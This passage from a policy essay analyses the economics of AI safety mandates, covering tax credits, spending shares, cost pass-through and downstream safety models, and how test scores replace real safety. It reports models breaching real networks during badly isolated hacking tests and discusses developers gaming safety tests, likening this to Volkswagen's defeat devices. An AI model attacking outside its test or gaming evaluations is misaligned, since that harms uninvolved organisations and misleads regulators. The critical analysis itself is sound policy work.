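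Companies would respond differently depending on what was taxed. A tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages efficient computing, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages more predictable demand. Electricity use and reserved capacity are both easy to measure, but officials would find it harder to decide which electricity counts as AI use. A search engine, for example, may use electricity to produce results that later help train a model. Companies might also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

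Faivre and Cen acknowledge these difficulties, along with the risks of political capture and lost innovation, and present taxes as a complement to other rules. They think some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to taxation. A tax on catastrophic risk would have to use a test score or some other proxy, because nobody can measure the risk directly.

### Arbel's positive incentives

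Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks rewards stand a better chance than penalties while Washington is hostile to regulation. His main proposal, with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, is a tax credit for safety research. He compares it to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led to hundreds of new treatments for rare diseases. The act's tax credit encouraged drug companies to shift money they already had into that work.

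He sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured but, by his account, gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent. A credit might help a research manager argue for more compute. The orphan drug precedent is less clear than it sounds because the 1983 Act also gave approved drugs seven years of market exclusivity, which may have mattered as much as the credit.

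Arbel would also give customers a tax credit for using certified AI services, and offers 10 per cent as an example. A business that spent $2 million a year on a certified model would save $200,000, which would give developers everywhere a reason to seek certification if they wanted American customers. But if customers bought $50 billion of certified services a year, the credit would cost the government $5 billion, much of it for purchases they would have made anyway. The credit would also require meaningful certification criteria, and Arbel admits that the full criteria may not exist yet.

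Some of his other ideas cost less. Certified companies could get priority for government contracts and faster security clearances. Patents on safety methods, with compulsory licensing at modest rates, would let inventors earn something while their rivals could still use the methods. The president could award a medal to perhaps three organizations a year, provided they publish some of their safety practices or tools.

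The medal is modelled on the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an estimate that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the analysis. He also cites a government programme that recognizes safe workplaces, where injury rates are about half the industry average. That is weak evidence for the effect of recognition, since workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to apply.

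The main objection to a safety research credit is that companies could claim it for ordinary development. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so the same project may improve both. He replies that nobody would risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But companies might not need an elaborate scheme to describe ambiguous work as safety research, and a larger credit would tempt them more.

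Arbel argues that these measures have little downside. Jensen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that, because companies could use extra revenue from government contracts, as they could cheap compute, to improve performance rather than safety. A credit limited to safety research carries less of this risk and would fit well with a mandate that sets companies a deadline for producing results.

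### A minimum share for safety

Another way to increase safety research is to require it. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. None of the four frontier AI laws contains such a requirement.

A company required to spend a third of its budget on safety would spend $1 on safety research for every $2 on other research. The rule would act like a 50 per cent surcharge on capability research, except that the company would keep the money and spend it on safety. One advantage over a fixed grant is that safety spending would grow automatically as the race became more expensive.

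But a minimum share is not technology-forcing, because it sets how much a company spends, not what it achieves. A company could meet it by funding unproductive research or relabelling existing work. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety or as product development. Large sums would depend on such decisions, since a company with a $9 billion research budget would need $3 billion of qualifying work.

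Keeping safety's share of spending constant might not keep risk constant either. In Jensen and colleagues' model, doubling both safety and performance spending makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. With the values used earlier and θ at 1.5, doubling both would lower a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to about 77 per cent. Safety spending would then have to grow faster than performance spending to hold the risk steady.

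### Fees, compute and grants so far

The levies in New York and Illinois are the closest existing measures to a surcharge. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires large developers to share the regulator's costs and to renew their filings at least every two years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill had no such charge and that California's law has none.

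The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has a similar fee with yearly filings and lets the state recover any shortfall from previous years. Neither law sets an amount or specifies whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or the number of companies.

The sums are likely to be small. New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If six companies shared that equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. The company in the earlier example, with annual revenue of $20 billion, takes in that much in roughly 45 minutes.

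A levy of this kind does not reward safety, because a careful developer and a careless one could owe the same amount. But it gives the regulator money for expert staff without a yearly fight over general taxes. New York is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital.

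Public compute is less closely tied to safety. SB 53 directs California to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which can be built only if the legislature funds it. New York's Empire AI, a computing centre for universities, began with more than $400 million in public and private funding and supports many kinds of research. Jensen and colleagues' warning about cheap compute applies less here, because most academic researchers aren't competing to build the most capable model.

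Direct grants for safety research have been much smaller. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, with philanthropic support. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by several companies and charities. Grants of this size can't pay for many experiments on the largest models. But academic researchers usually publish their findings, so every developer can use them, whereas a company that invents a safety method with the help of a tax credit can keep it secret.

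## Who ends up paying for a safety mandate?

The developer pays for a safety mandate first, but its customers, investors, downstream firms or complete outsiders may eventually bear much of the cost. The split depends mostly on whether the cost grows with each sale, how many sellers compete and how easily customers can switch. Economic theory explains fairly well how these costs shift, but the amounts are much less certain because published estimates of what frontier AI laws cost a developer are hard to find.

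### Fixed costs and costs per unit

A technology-forcing mandate usually brings both fixed costs and per-unit costs. Carmakers, for example, paid once for research on catalytic converters and then paid for a converter in every car. For an AI developer, writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor is a fixed cost, because it costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Running a second model to screen every answer for dangerous content is a per-unit cost, because the developer pays for it each time a customer uses the product.

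Costs per unit tend to raise prices. In a competitive market, the share that reaches customers is:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity measures how strongly the quantity sold responds to the price. If customers buy 2 per cent less when the price rises by 1 per cent, the demand elasticity is 2, ignoring the minus sign. Whichever side of the market can adjust more easily pays less of the cost.

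Suppose that screening adds 20 cents to the cost of processing a million tokens, the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1. The pass-through is 75 per cent, so the price rises by 15 cents and sellers absorb the other 5. If customers could easily switch to open-weight models that the mandate did not cover, the demand elasticity might be 6. The pass-through would then be a third, and the price would rise by less than 7 cents.

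The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to influence the price, which is a poor description of frontier AI. Economists often model a market with a few large sellers as Cournot competition, in which each seller chooses how much to sell. With *m* identical sellers, a constant cost per unit and a straight-line demand curve, the pass-through is *m* ÷ (*m* + 1). A monopolist would pass on half the added cost, and three sellers would pass on three-quarters. The competitive formula would wrongly give 100 per cent, because supply is infinitely elastic when the cost per unit is constant.

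The result is different for other demand curves. If the demand elasticity stays at 3 whatever the price, a monopolist's most profitable price is 1.5 times its cost per unit. An extra 20 cents of cost per unit would therefore raise the price by 30 cents, which is more than the added cost. A regulator would need to know a good deal about demand for AI to predict which outcome was likely.

If a developer already charges its most profitable price, a fixed cost such as a $20 million audit bill falls first on its investors. The developer can't recover the money by charging more, because it would lose more from lower sales than it would gain from the higher price. Customers may pay later if the bill drives out a competitor or deters a new one, since the remaining sellers could then raise their prices.

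Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on smaller firms. A $20 million bill is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual sales, but 4 per cent for one with $500 million. If both have a 10 per cent profit margin, the bill equals 0.5 per cent of the larger company's profit and 40 per cent of the smaller one's.

### Published cost estimates

A limited search found no estimate of what SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act would cost a developer. The official figures for SB 53 concern the state's own spending, and a California Legislature analysis describes the possible costs of running the CalCompute cluster and enforcing the whistleblower rules as "unknown but potentially significant".

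The European Commission estimated costs when it proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher estimate a few months later. Both were based on an early draft that regulated "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so neither estimate covers frontier developers' obligations.

The closest American estimates also concern other kinds of law. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four large language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The International Center for Law & Economics relies on ITIF's 2022 estimate of what companies would pay to comply with differing state privacy laws.

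| Estimate | Rules covered | Amount | Method | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | High-risk uses under the draft EU AI Act | €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000 | Impact assessment | Was proposing the law |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Draft EU AI Act | €31 billion over five years | Extrapolation from the Commission's cost figures | Think tank critical of the draft |
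| Rinehart, 2025 | California's AB 1018 | $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years | Answers from four language models | Critic of the bill |
| ITIF, 2022 | State privacy laws | Over $1 trillion over ten years | Cost of separate compliance systems in different states | Think tank whose figure supports the case for one national law |

These numbers are hard to compare because some are per system or per firm and others are for a whole economy. The economy-wide estimates depend heavily on how many businesses a law covers. Rinehart calculates that AB 1018 could cost between billions and low trillions of dollars over ten years, a roughly thousandfold range, if only 5 per cent of businesses complied. The American Enterprise Institute published the article with a warning that the estimates vary widely.

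AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls conventional estimates "notoriously unreliable". It instead asks ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow new privacy provisions and an export-control rule. Using language models is understandable because companies rarely publish their compliance budgets. But a chatbot has no access to a company's payroll or existing procedures, and several chatbots might agree only because they learned from similar documents.

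Even a developer's own accounts might not settle how much a safety law costs it. Suppose it employs 30 people on safety testing and reporting at $400,000 each, or $12 million a year. If it would have employed 25 of them without the law, the law has added only $2 million. An opponent of the law could cite the $12 million and a supporter the $2 million. The gap between the two figures could be large for SB 53, because the leading developers had published safety frameworks before it passed.

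Judging only by their texts, SB 1047 would probably have cost developers more than SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen lists several SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 leaves out, including annual third-party audits and safety procedures before training. SB 1047 would also have spread the direct costs more widely because it placed duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS points out, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

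### When safety spending moves up the supply chain

A safety mandate on any one company may lead its suppliers and customers to change their own safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an upstream provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing downstream firms. These firms could be travel agencies, for example, that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine.

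An agency can reduce these accidents by training the chatbot further on its own data. The provider can also do more safety training before selling access. The provider pays nothing when accidents happen, but it can charge more for a safer model.

The provider trains on *n* safety examples and each firm adds *k* of its own. The resulting level of safety is:

safety = *k* + *n*^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to a firm's particular work. Each additional example prevents fewer accidents than the last. A firm therefore keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saved. If *k*_m is the level at which that happens, the firm invests:

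*k* = max(0, *k*_m − *n*^ρ)

Each firm adds just enough to the provider's work to reach a fixed safety target. Suppose the target, *k*_m, is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so the provider contributes the square root of the number of examples it uses, *n*. If the provider uses 1,600 examples, it contributes 40 and each firm adds 60. If a mandate makes the provider use 6,400 examples, it contributes 80 and each firm adds only 20, so safety stays at 100. The mandate makes the product safer only if it requires more than 10,000 examples, because at 10,000 the provider meets the target alone and the firms have nothing left to cut.

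The mandate still changes who pays. Suppose there are 160 downstream firms, each example costs $1,000, and the provider and firms have equal bargaining power over a flat subscription fee. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider would choose 1,600 examples without a mandate. Increasing the number to 6,400 costs the provider an extra $4.8 million and saves the firms $6.4 million. The provider gets half of that saving through higher fees, so it is $1.6 million worse off, while the firms are $3.2 million better off.

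This example also explains why Tsoy finds that a provider may spend too little on safety. The extra examples would save the industry $1.6 million overall, but the provider wouldn't pay for them because so much of the benefit goes to its customers.

With the same numbers, different rules would have these effects:

| Rule | Provider's examples | Each firm's examples | Safety | Total cost of examples |
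|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 60 | 100 | $11.2 million |
| Provider uses at least 6,400 | 6,400 | 20 | 100 | $9.6 million |
| Provider uses at least 14,400 | 14,400 | 0 | 120 | $14.4 million |
| Firms reach safety of at least 120 | 1,600 | 80 | 120 | $14.4 million |
| Provider uses at least 6,400 and firms reach at least 120 | 6,400 | 40 | 120 | $12.8 million |

A rule on either the provider or the firms alone can raise safety to 120, but combining the two is cheaper. The firms would likewise pass part of the cost of the downstream rule to the provider, because the rule would make access to the model less valuable to them and they would negotiate lower fees. If the rule were too strict, the firms might stop using the model, just as an overly strict upstream rule might drive the provider out of the market.

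Fees can also undo a legislature's decision about who is liable for accidents. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider raises its fees to compensate, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. Adding new liability has a less certain effect, because it makes safety training more worthwhile but the whole business less profitable. The lower profit can reduce spending on safety if training can't prevent many of the accidents.

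### Why another model predicts a backfire

In Tsoy's model, a weak rule on downstream firms has no effect. If the firms already aim for a safety level of 100, requiring 90 changes no one's decisions. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, presents a model in which such a rule can make the product less safe.

In a simple version of the game, the upstream creator raises safety from zero and the downstream specialist raises it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each player's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each player receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

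Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The creator can now contribute nothing to safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or abandon the product. The specialist spends 0.2401 of its 0.245 revenue and keeps 0.0049, losing nearly all its profit, while the creator spends nothing and keeps 0.245. The product also becomes slightly less safe than it was before the mandate.

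Letting the creator and the specialist renegotiate their revenue shares still leaves the specialist without a profit. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the two choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The creator gets about 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist only breaks even, and safety is still 0.49.

Regulating both players works much better. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each adds 0.5. Each spends 0.25, four times as much as without regulation, but revenue doubles, so each keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Neither would have spent that much voluntarily, because it could not rely on the other to do its share.

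The two models differ in what a downstream firm does when its supplier cuts back. Laufer's unregulated specialist adds 0.25 of safety whatever the creator has done, so a creator that neglects safety ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. A legal minimum weakens the creator's incentive because the specialist has to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms always aim for the same total and would fill the gap without any rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new way to save money. Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to Laufer's quadratic costs and to the lack of a direct model of downstream competition and bargaining.

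Real firms probably behave in both ways. A bank with its own safety team may know what error rate it will accept and adjust its testing to meet that rate. A small app maker may run the same few checks on every model it buys. Neither paper uses data from actual companies, so a regulator would have to find out which kind of firm is more common. It could start by asking downstream firms whether they cut their own testing when a supplier released a safer model.

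Both models assume that the government can enforce its rules perfectly. Tsoy's also leaves out catastrophic risks. Its accidents increase in proportion to use, which makes sense for a chatbot's bad travel advice. But a single user might cause a disaster with a biological weapon, and the damage could far exceed what any downstream firm could pay. Laufer and colleagues reduce safety to one number that customers will pay for, and the players' profits don't include losses to anyone else.

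The result that it doesn't matter which company the legislature makes liable also depends on both companies being able to pay. Suppose an accident causes $100 million of damage and the responsible travel agency has only $5 million. If the agency alone is liable, the victims go without the other $95 million. Making a rich provider liable would get them compensation.

### Costs to outsiders

Safety testing can harm people who have no connection to the developer. Developers typically test hacking ability by having a model break into a mock network. If they accidentally leave the test system connected to the internet, the model may attack a real network instead. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had breached real organizations during badly configured tests.

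The organization under attack then has to investigate, repair its systems and perhaps warn its own customers. It never agreed to take part in the test, and it may not be compensated unless the developer offers to pay or a court orders it to. The developer's testing budget would not include these costs, so even an accurate estimate of compliance costs would leave them out.

A mandate that requires more tests for dangerous capabilities could increase the risk that one of them breaches a real network. It would not create that risk, because developers ran such tests before the frontier AI laws took effect. If each test had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a breach, 200 tests would have about an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one, and 2,000 tests would have about an 86 per cent chance.

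One reason to regulate how developers run tests is that a model that attacks the wrong target in a test could do the same after release. A mandate could require developers to isolate test systems, have an outside party check the isolation before each series of tests, and promptly tell any affected organization. It could also make developers pay for damage from their tests whether or not they were careless. Otherwise, a victim might have to prove carelessness using records that only the developer holds. Developers could insure against such claims, and insurers would have their own reasons to check the precautions.

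Tsoy finds that counting harm to customers does not always justify more spending on safety. Better safety training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more, and the added use can cause more of the accidents that training doesn't prevent.

People may also pay for another state's law. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that state AI rules impose costs across the country while the state that passed them keeps the benefits. If a developer charges the same price everywhere, customers in Texas help pay to comply with California's law. But the argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because safeguards that prevent a pandemic or a large cyberattack would protect Texans too.

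### Do mandates protect incumbents?

The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that compliance costs favour established firms by keeping out smaller ones, which cannot easily absorb the fixed cost of legal review and paperwork. The argument is sound, though incomplete. A $20 million bill is 80 times larger, relative to revenue, for the $500 million company than for the $40 billion one.

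But existing American laws place most of their duties on established companies. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) emphasizes that SB 53's most significant obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If a large developer has to spend $20 million to comply and a start-up doesn't, the law gives the start-up a small advantage.

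Smaller frontier developers are exempt from some requirements, but, as ZwillGen explains, they must still publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. This is unlikely to deter many start-ups, since a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to produce the report.

The exemption does less for companies about to outgrow it. A developer whose revenue rises from $450 million to $550 million could face the whole $20 million bill, or 3.6 per cent of its revenue, while its largest rival pays 0.05 per cent. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows. SB 53 already has a little flexibility. Large developers can propose a different schedule for the risk assessments they would otherwise send to the state every three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses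 Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

The exemption also doesn't protect downstream start-ups from higher prices. If the price of access to a frontier model rose by 2 per cent, a start-up that spends 40 per cent of its revenue on access and couldn't raise its own prices would spend an extra 0.8 per cent of its revenue. It might bear a heavier burden than the developer, even though no frontier law applies to it.

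Differing state laws could add to the fixed costs. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that these costs multiply with each new state. It gives the example of a company that sells recruitment software in New York City, Colorado and California and has to follow three sets of definitions and documentation rules. It also cites ITIF's estimate that small businesses would bear at least $200 billion of the $1 trillion cost of differing privacy laws. A fifth of the total doesn't by itself show that small businesses would pay more than their share.

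Frontier laws overlap much more. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies differences in registration, incident deadlines and the power to write rules. A developer could meet both states' deadlines by reporting every serious incident within New York's 72 hours, or within 24 hours when California's shorter limit for imminent danger applies. It could also reuse most of its California framework. The second state's law should therefore cost it much less than the first, unless regulators interpret similar wording differently.

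The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether safety mandates shield them from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them. But Anthropic supported the later state laws, which mostly required what it already did. Laufer and colleagues offer a less suspicious explanation for why companies sometimes ask for regulation. In their model, both players can earn more when the law forces each to do its share, so they would be willing to pay for such a law.

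The incumbency argument would be stronger against a full technology-forcing mandate than against the present laws, because inventing a safeguard is a fixed cost and probably a much larger one than writing reports. A $50 million research programme is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for the $40 billion company and 10 per cent for the $500 million one. Exempting the smaller company would remove that burden but leave its models without the safeguard, however dangerous they were.

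Small developers might avoid most of the research cost if they could buy the safeguard from someone else. Carmakers could buy catalysts from suppliers such as Engelhard, which turned part of a fixed cost into a cost per car. An independent company could sell an AI safeguard in the same way. But if an incumbent invented the safeguard first and held the patent, the mandate would force smaller rivals to buy from a competitor. The incumbent could charge them high prices or, unless the law required it to license the method, refuse to sell.

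## When does passing the test replace being safe?

Passing the test replaces being safe when a developer can raise its score more easily by preparing for the test than by making its model safer. Sociologists and economists described the general problem decades ago, and Volkswagen is the clearest example under a technology-forcing mandate. The evidence for AI is thinner because no frontier AI law requires developers to pass a safety test. Most of that evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software and from tests that researchers ran for other purposes.

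### How a rule becomes an end in itself

The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large organization needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. In time, staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, where following the rules defeats their purpose.

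Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he didn't qualify because the expedition had taken him out of the country, although he had travelled on a ship flying the American flag. The officials weren't cheating, and a developer's compliance staff could make the same kind of honest mistake by completing every step of a safety framework that doesn't mention their model's main danger.

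In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, made the related point that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law is about incentives, whereas Merton's officials acted mostly out of habit.

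If developers haven't trained their models for a safety test, the models that refuse more dangerous requests on the test probably refuse more of them elsewhere too, so the score is informative. If a law makes sales depend on the score, developers will look for the easiest ways to raise it, and some of those will have no effect outside the test. Compute thresholds have a similar problem, since a developer can stay below one and improve its model in ways the threshold doesn't count.

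### Rewarding one task out of two

Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much harm a target will do, or when it will do none. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out both for an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. Some teachers might also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did when she gave her pupils the answers. She was caught in 1989.

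In a simple version of the model, the employer pays a worker a rate α for each unit of the measured task and can't reward the other task at all. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

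Suppose B₁ is 2 and B₂ is 3. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, so the employer would do better to offer no reward. But measured work can also make unmeasured work easier. If each extra unit of measured work adds half a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate rises to 3.5.

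Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider jobs that are worthless unless some unmeasured work is done. The employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and annoying. A contractor racing for a bonus might neglect quality, which is much harder for a homeowner to specify than a date.

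This argument against any mandate built around a single safety test assumes that the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without a reward, as a conscientious teacher would. Developers have some commercial reasons to make their models safe in ways no test covers, but they bear only part of the losses from a disaster. A developer that was already neglecting the untested dangers would have little work on them to give up for the test.

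One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could have one team prepare for the required tests and another look for dangers outside them, with a budget that didn't depend on the results. But the same executives would set both budgets, and only the team preparing for the tests could get the model approved for sale.

### An example with eight units of work

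Whether passing the test replaces being safe depends heavily on how much effort test preparation takes. Suppose each unit of general safety work adds 3 to a model's true safety and 1 to its test score, while each unit of test preparation adds 2 to the score and nothing to safety. A developer that puts 8 units into general work gets a safety level of 24 and a test score of 8.

A law now sets a pass mark of 12. If the developer keeps the same budget, it has to move 4 units from general work to preparation. This raises the score from 8 to 12 (4 + 8) but halves the model's safety, from 24 to 12. A regulator who looked only at scores would see a 50 per cent improvement.

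Now suppose that preparation adds only 0.5 to the score. The developer can't pass the test with its old budget of 8 units, because no way of dividing them gives a score above 8. The least it can add to pass is 4 units of general work, which brings safety to 36.

| Situation | General work | Preparation | Score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 8 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Preparation adds 2, same budget | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
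| Preparation adds 2, two extra units | 8 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Preparation adds 0.5, four extra units | 12 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

A unit of general safety work adds 1 to the score. If a unit of test preparation adds less than that, a developer can pass with less effort by doing real safety work. The outcome also depends on the developer's budget. A developer willing to spend two more units on preparation could leave its general work unchanged, and the mandate would waste money without making the model less safe. The danger is greatest for a company short of staff or time, which may describe any developer in a close race.

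### Volkswagen

The clearest real case arose under the emissions rules that grew out of the 1970 Clean Air Act. By the late 2000s, the American limit on nitrogen oxides for most new cars was 0.07 grams per mile, less than a fifth of the 0.4 grams that Congress had first demanded for 1976. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States as clean and economical. But controlling nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine could reduce fuel economy, wear out parts or make owners refill a tank of cleaning fluid more often.

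Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognize the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the engine's software detected these signs, it turned the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, it turned them down.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on real roads. The two Volkswagens they tested emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while a BMW diesel mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, it admitted that it had used software to cheat the official tests. The software was in about 482,000 American cars and about 11 million worldwide, and the scandal cost the company more than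 €30 billion.

The BMW's result suggests that the industry could build a diesel that met the standard without cheating. The weakness was in the test. American courts had insisted in the 1970s that a safety standard needed an objective, repeatable test, but a test that is the same every time is easy to recognize. In the example's terms, software that recognized the test greatly raised the score at almost no cost per car.

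AI developers might find it easier than carmakers to game a test without breaking the law. American rules explicitly banned "defeat devices", so Volkswagen's use of them was fraud, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. A developer that trained its model on thousands of questions resembling a safety test might break no rule, and could even argue that the training was safety work. Outsiders would also have more trouble catching it, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's emissions in ordinary driving, but there is no similar way to measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

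### New York City's audits of hiring software

Hiring has the longest record of compulsory testing for commercial AI. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such software has had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell applicants about the software. The law is not technology-forcing, because it sets no result that the software must achieve.

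The audit must report an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues' *Auditing the Audits* (2025), software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144. Some news reports nonetheless described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of bias.

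*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants after they checked what the students found and wrote to the employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

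The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no job openings in the city, and some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that their software fell outside the law, which covers a score only if the employer gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't check how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether an absence is lawful. The study takes its title from its term for this condition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

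The published results also looked surprisingly good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers also had a financial incentive to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could be used against the employer in a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid their worst results, but the pattern is what we would expect if they had.

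Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found that missing information about applicants could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.74.

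In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

The city's enforcement also depended on complaints. The responsible department, DCWP, testified that it had not received a significant number and was taking an "education-first approach". But when state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

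Local Law 144 led to a good deal of auditing, reporting and official review, but Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether discrimination had gone up or down. This is as much an example of Merton's goal displacement as of Goodhart's law. But since the law sets no pass mark, it provides little evidence about how far companies would go to reach one.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

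A test can mislead without any cheating if its score mostly measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in safety benchmarks. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

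Scores on two common benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, in which another language model grades a model's answers in 80 conversations. It was 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, in which users choose between answers from two anonymous models. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so MT-Bench was about as good a guide to general ability as tests designed to measure it.

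A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on a safety test and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". If a mandate used such a test, the pass rate would rise as models became more capable, even if nobody invented a safeguard. The mandate would look like successful technology forcing when developers had only done what they would have done anyway.

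The finding has limits. Few legislators would choose a ranking of chatbots by user preference as a test of catastrophic risk. Greater capability can also make a model somewhat safer by reducing its mistakes, although a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

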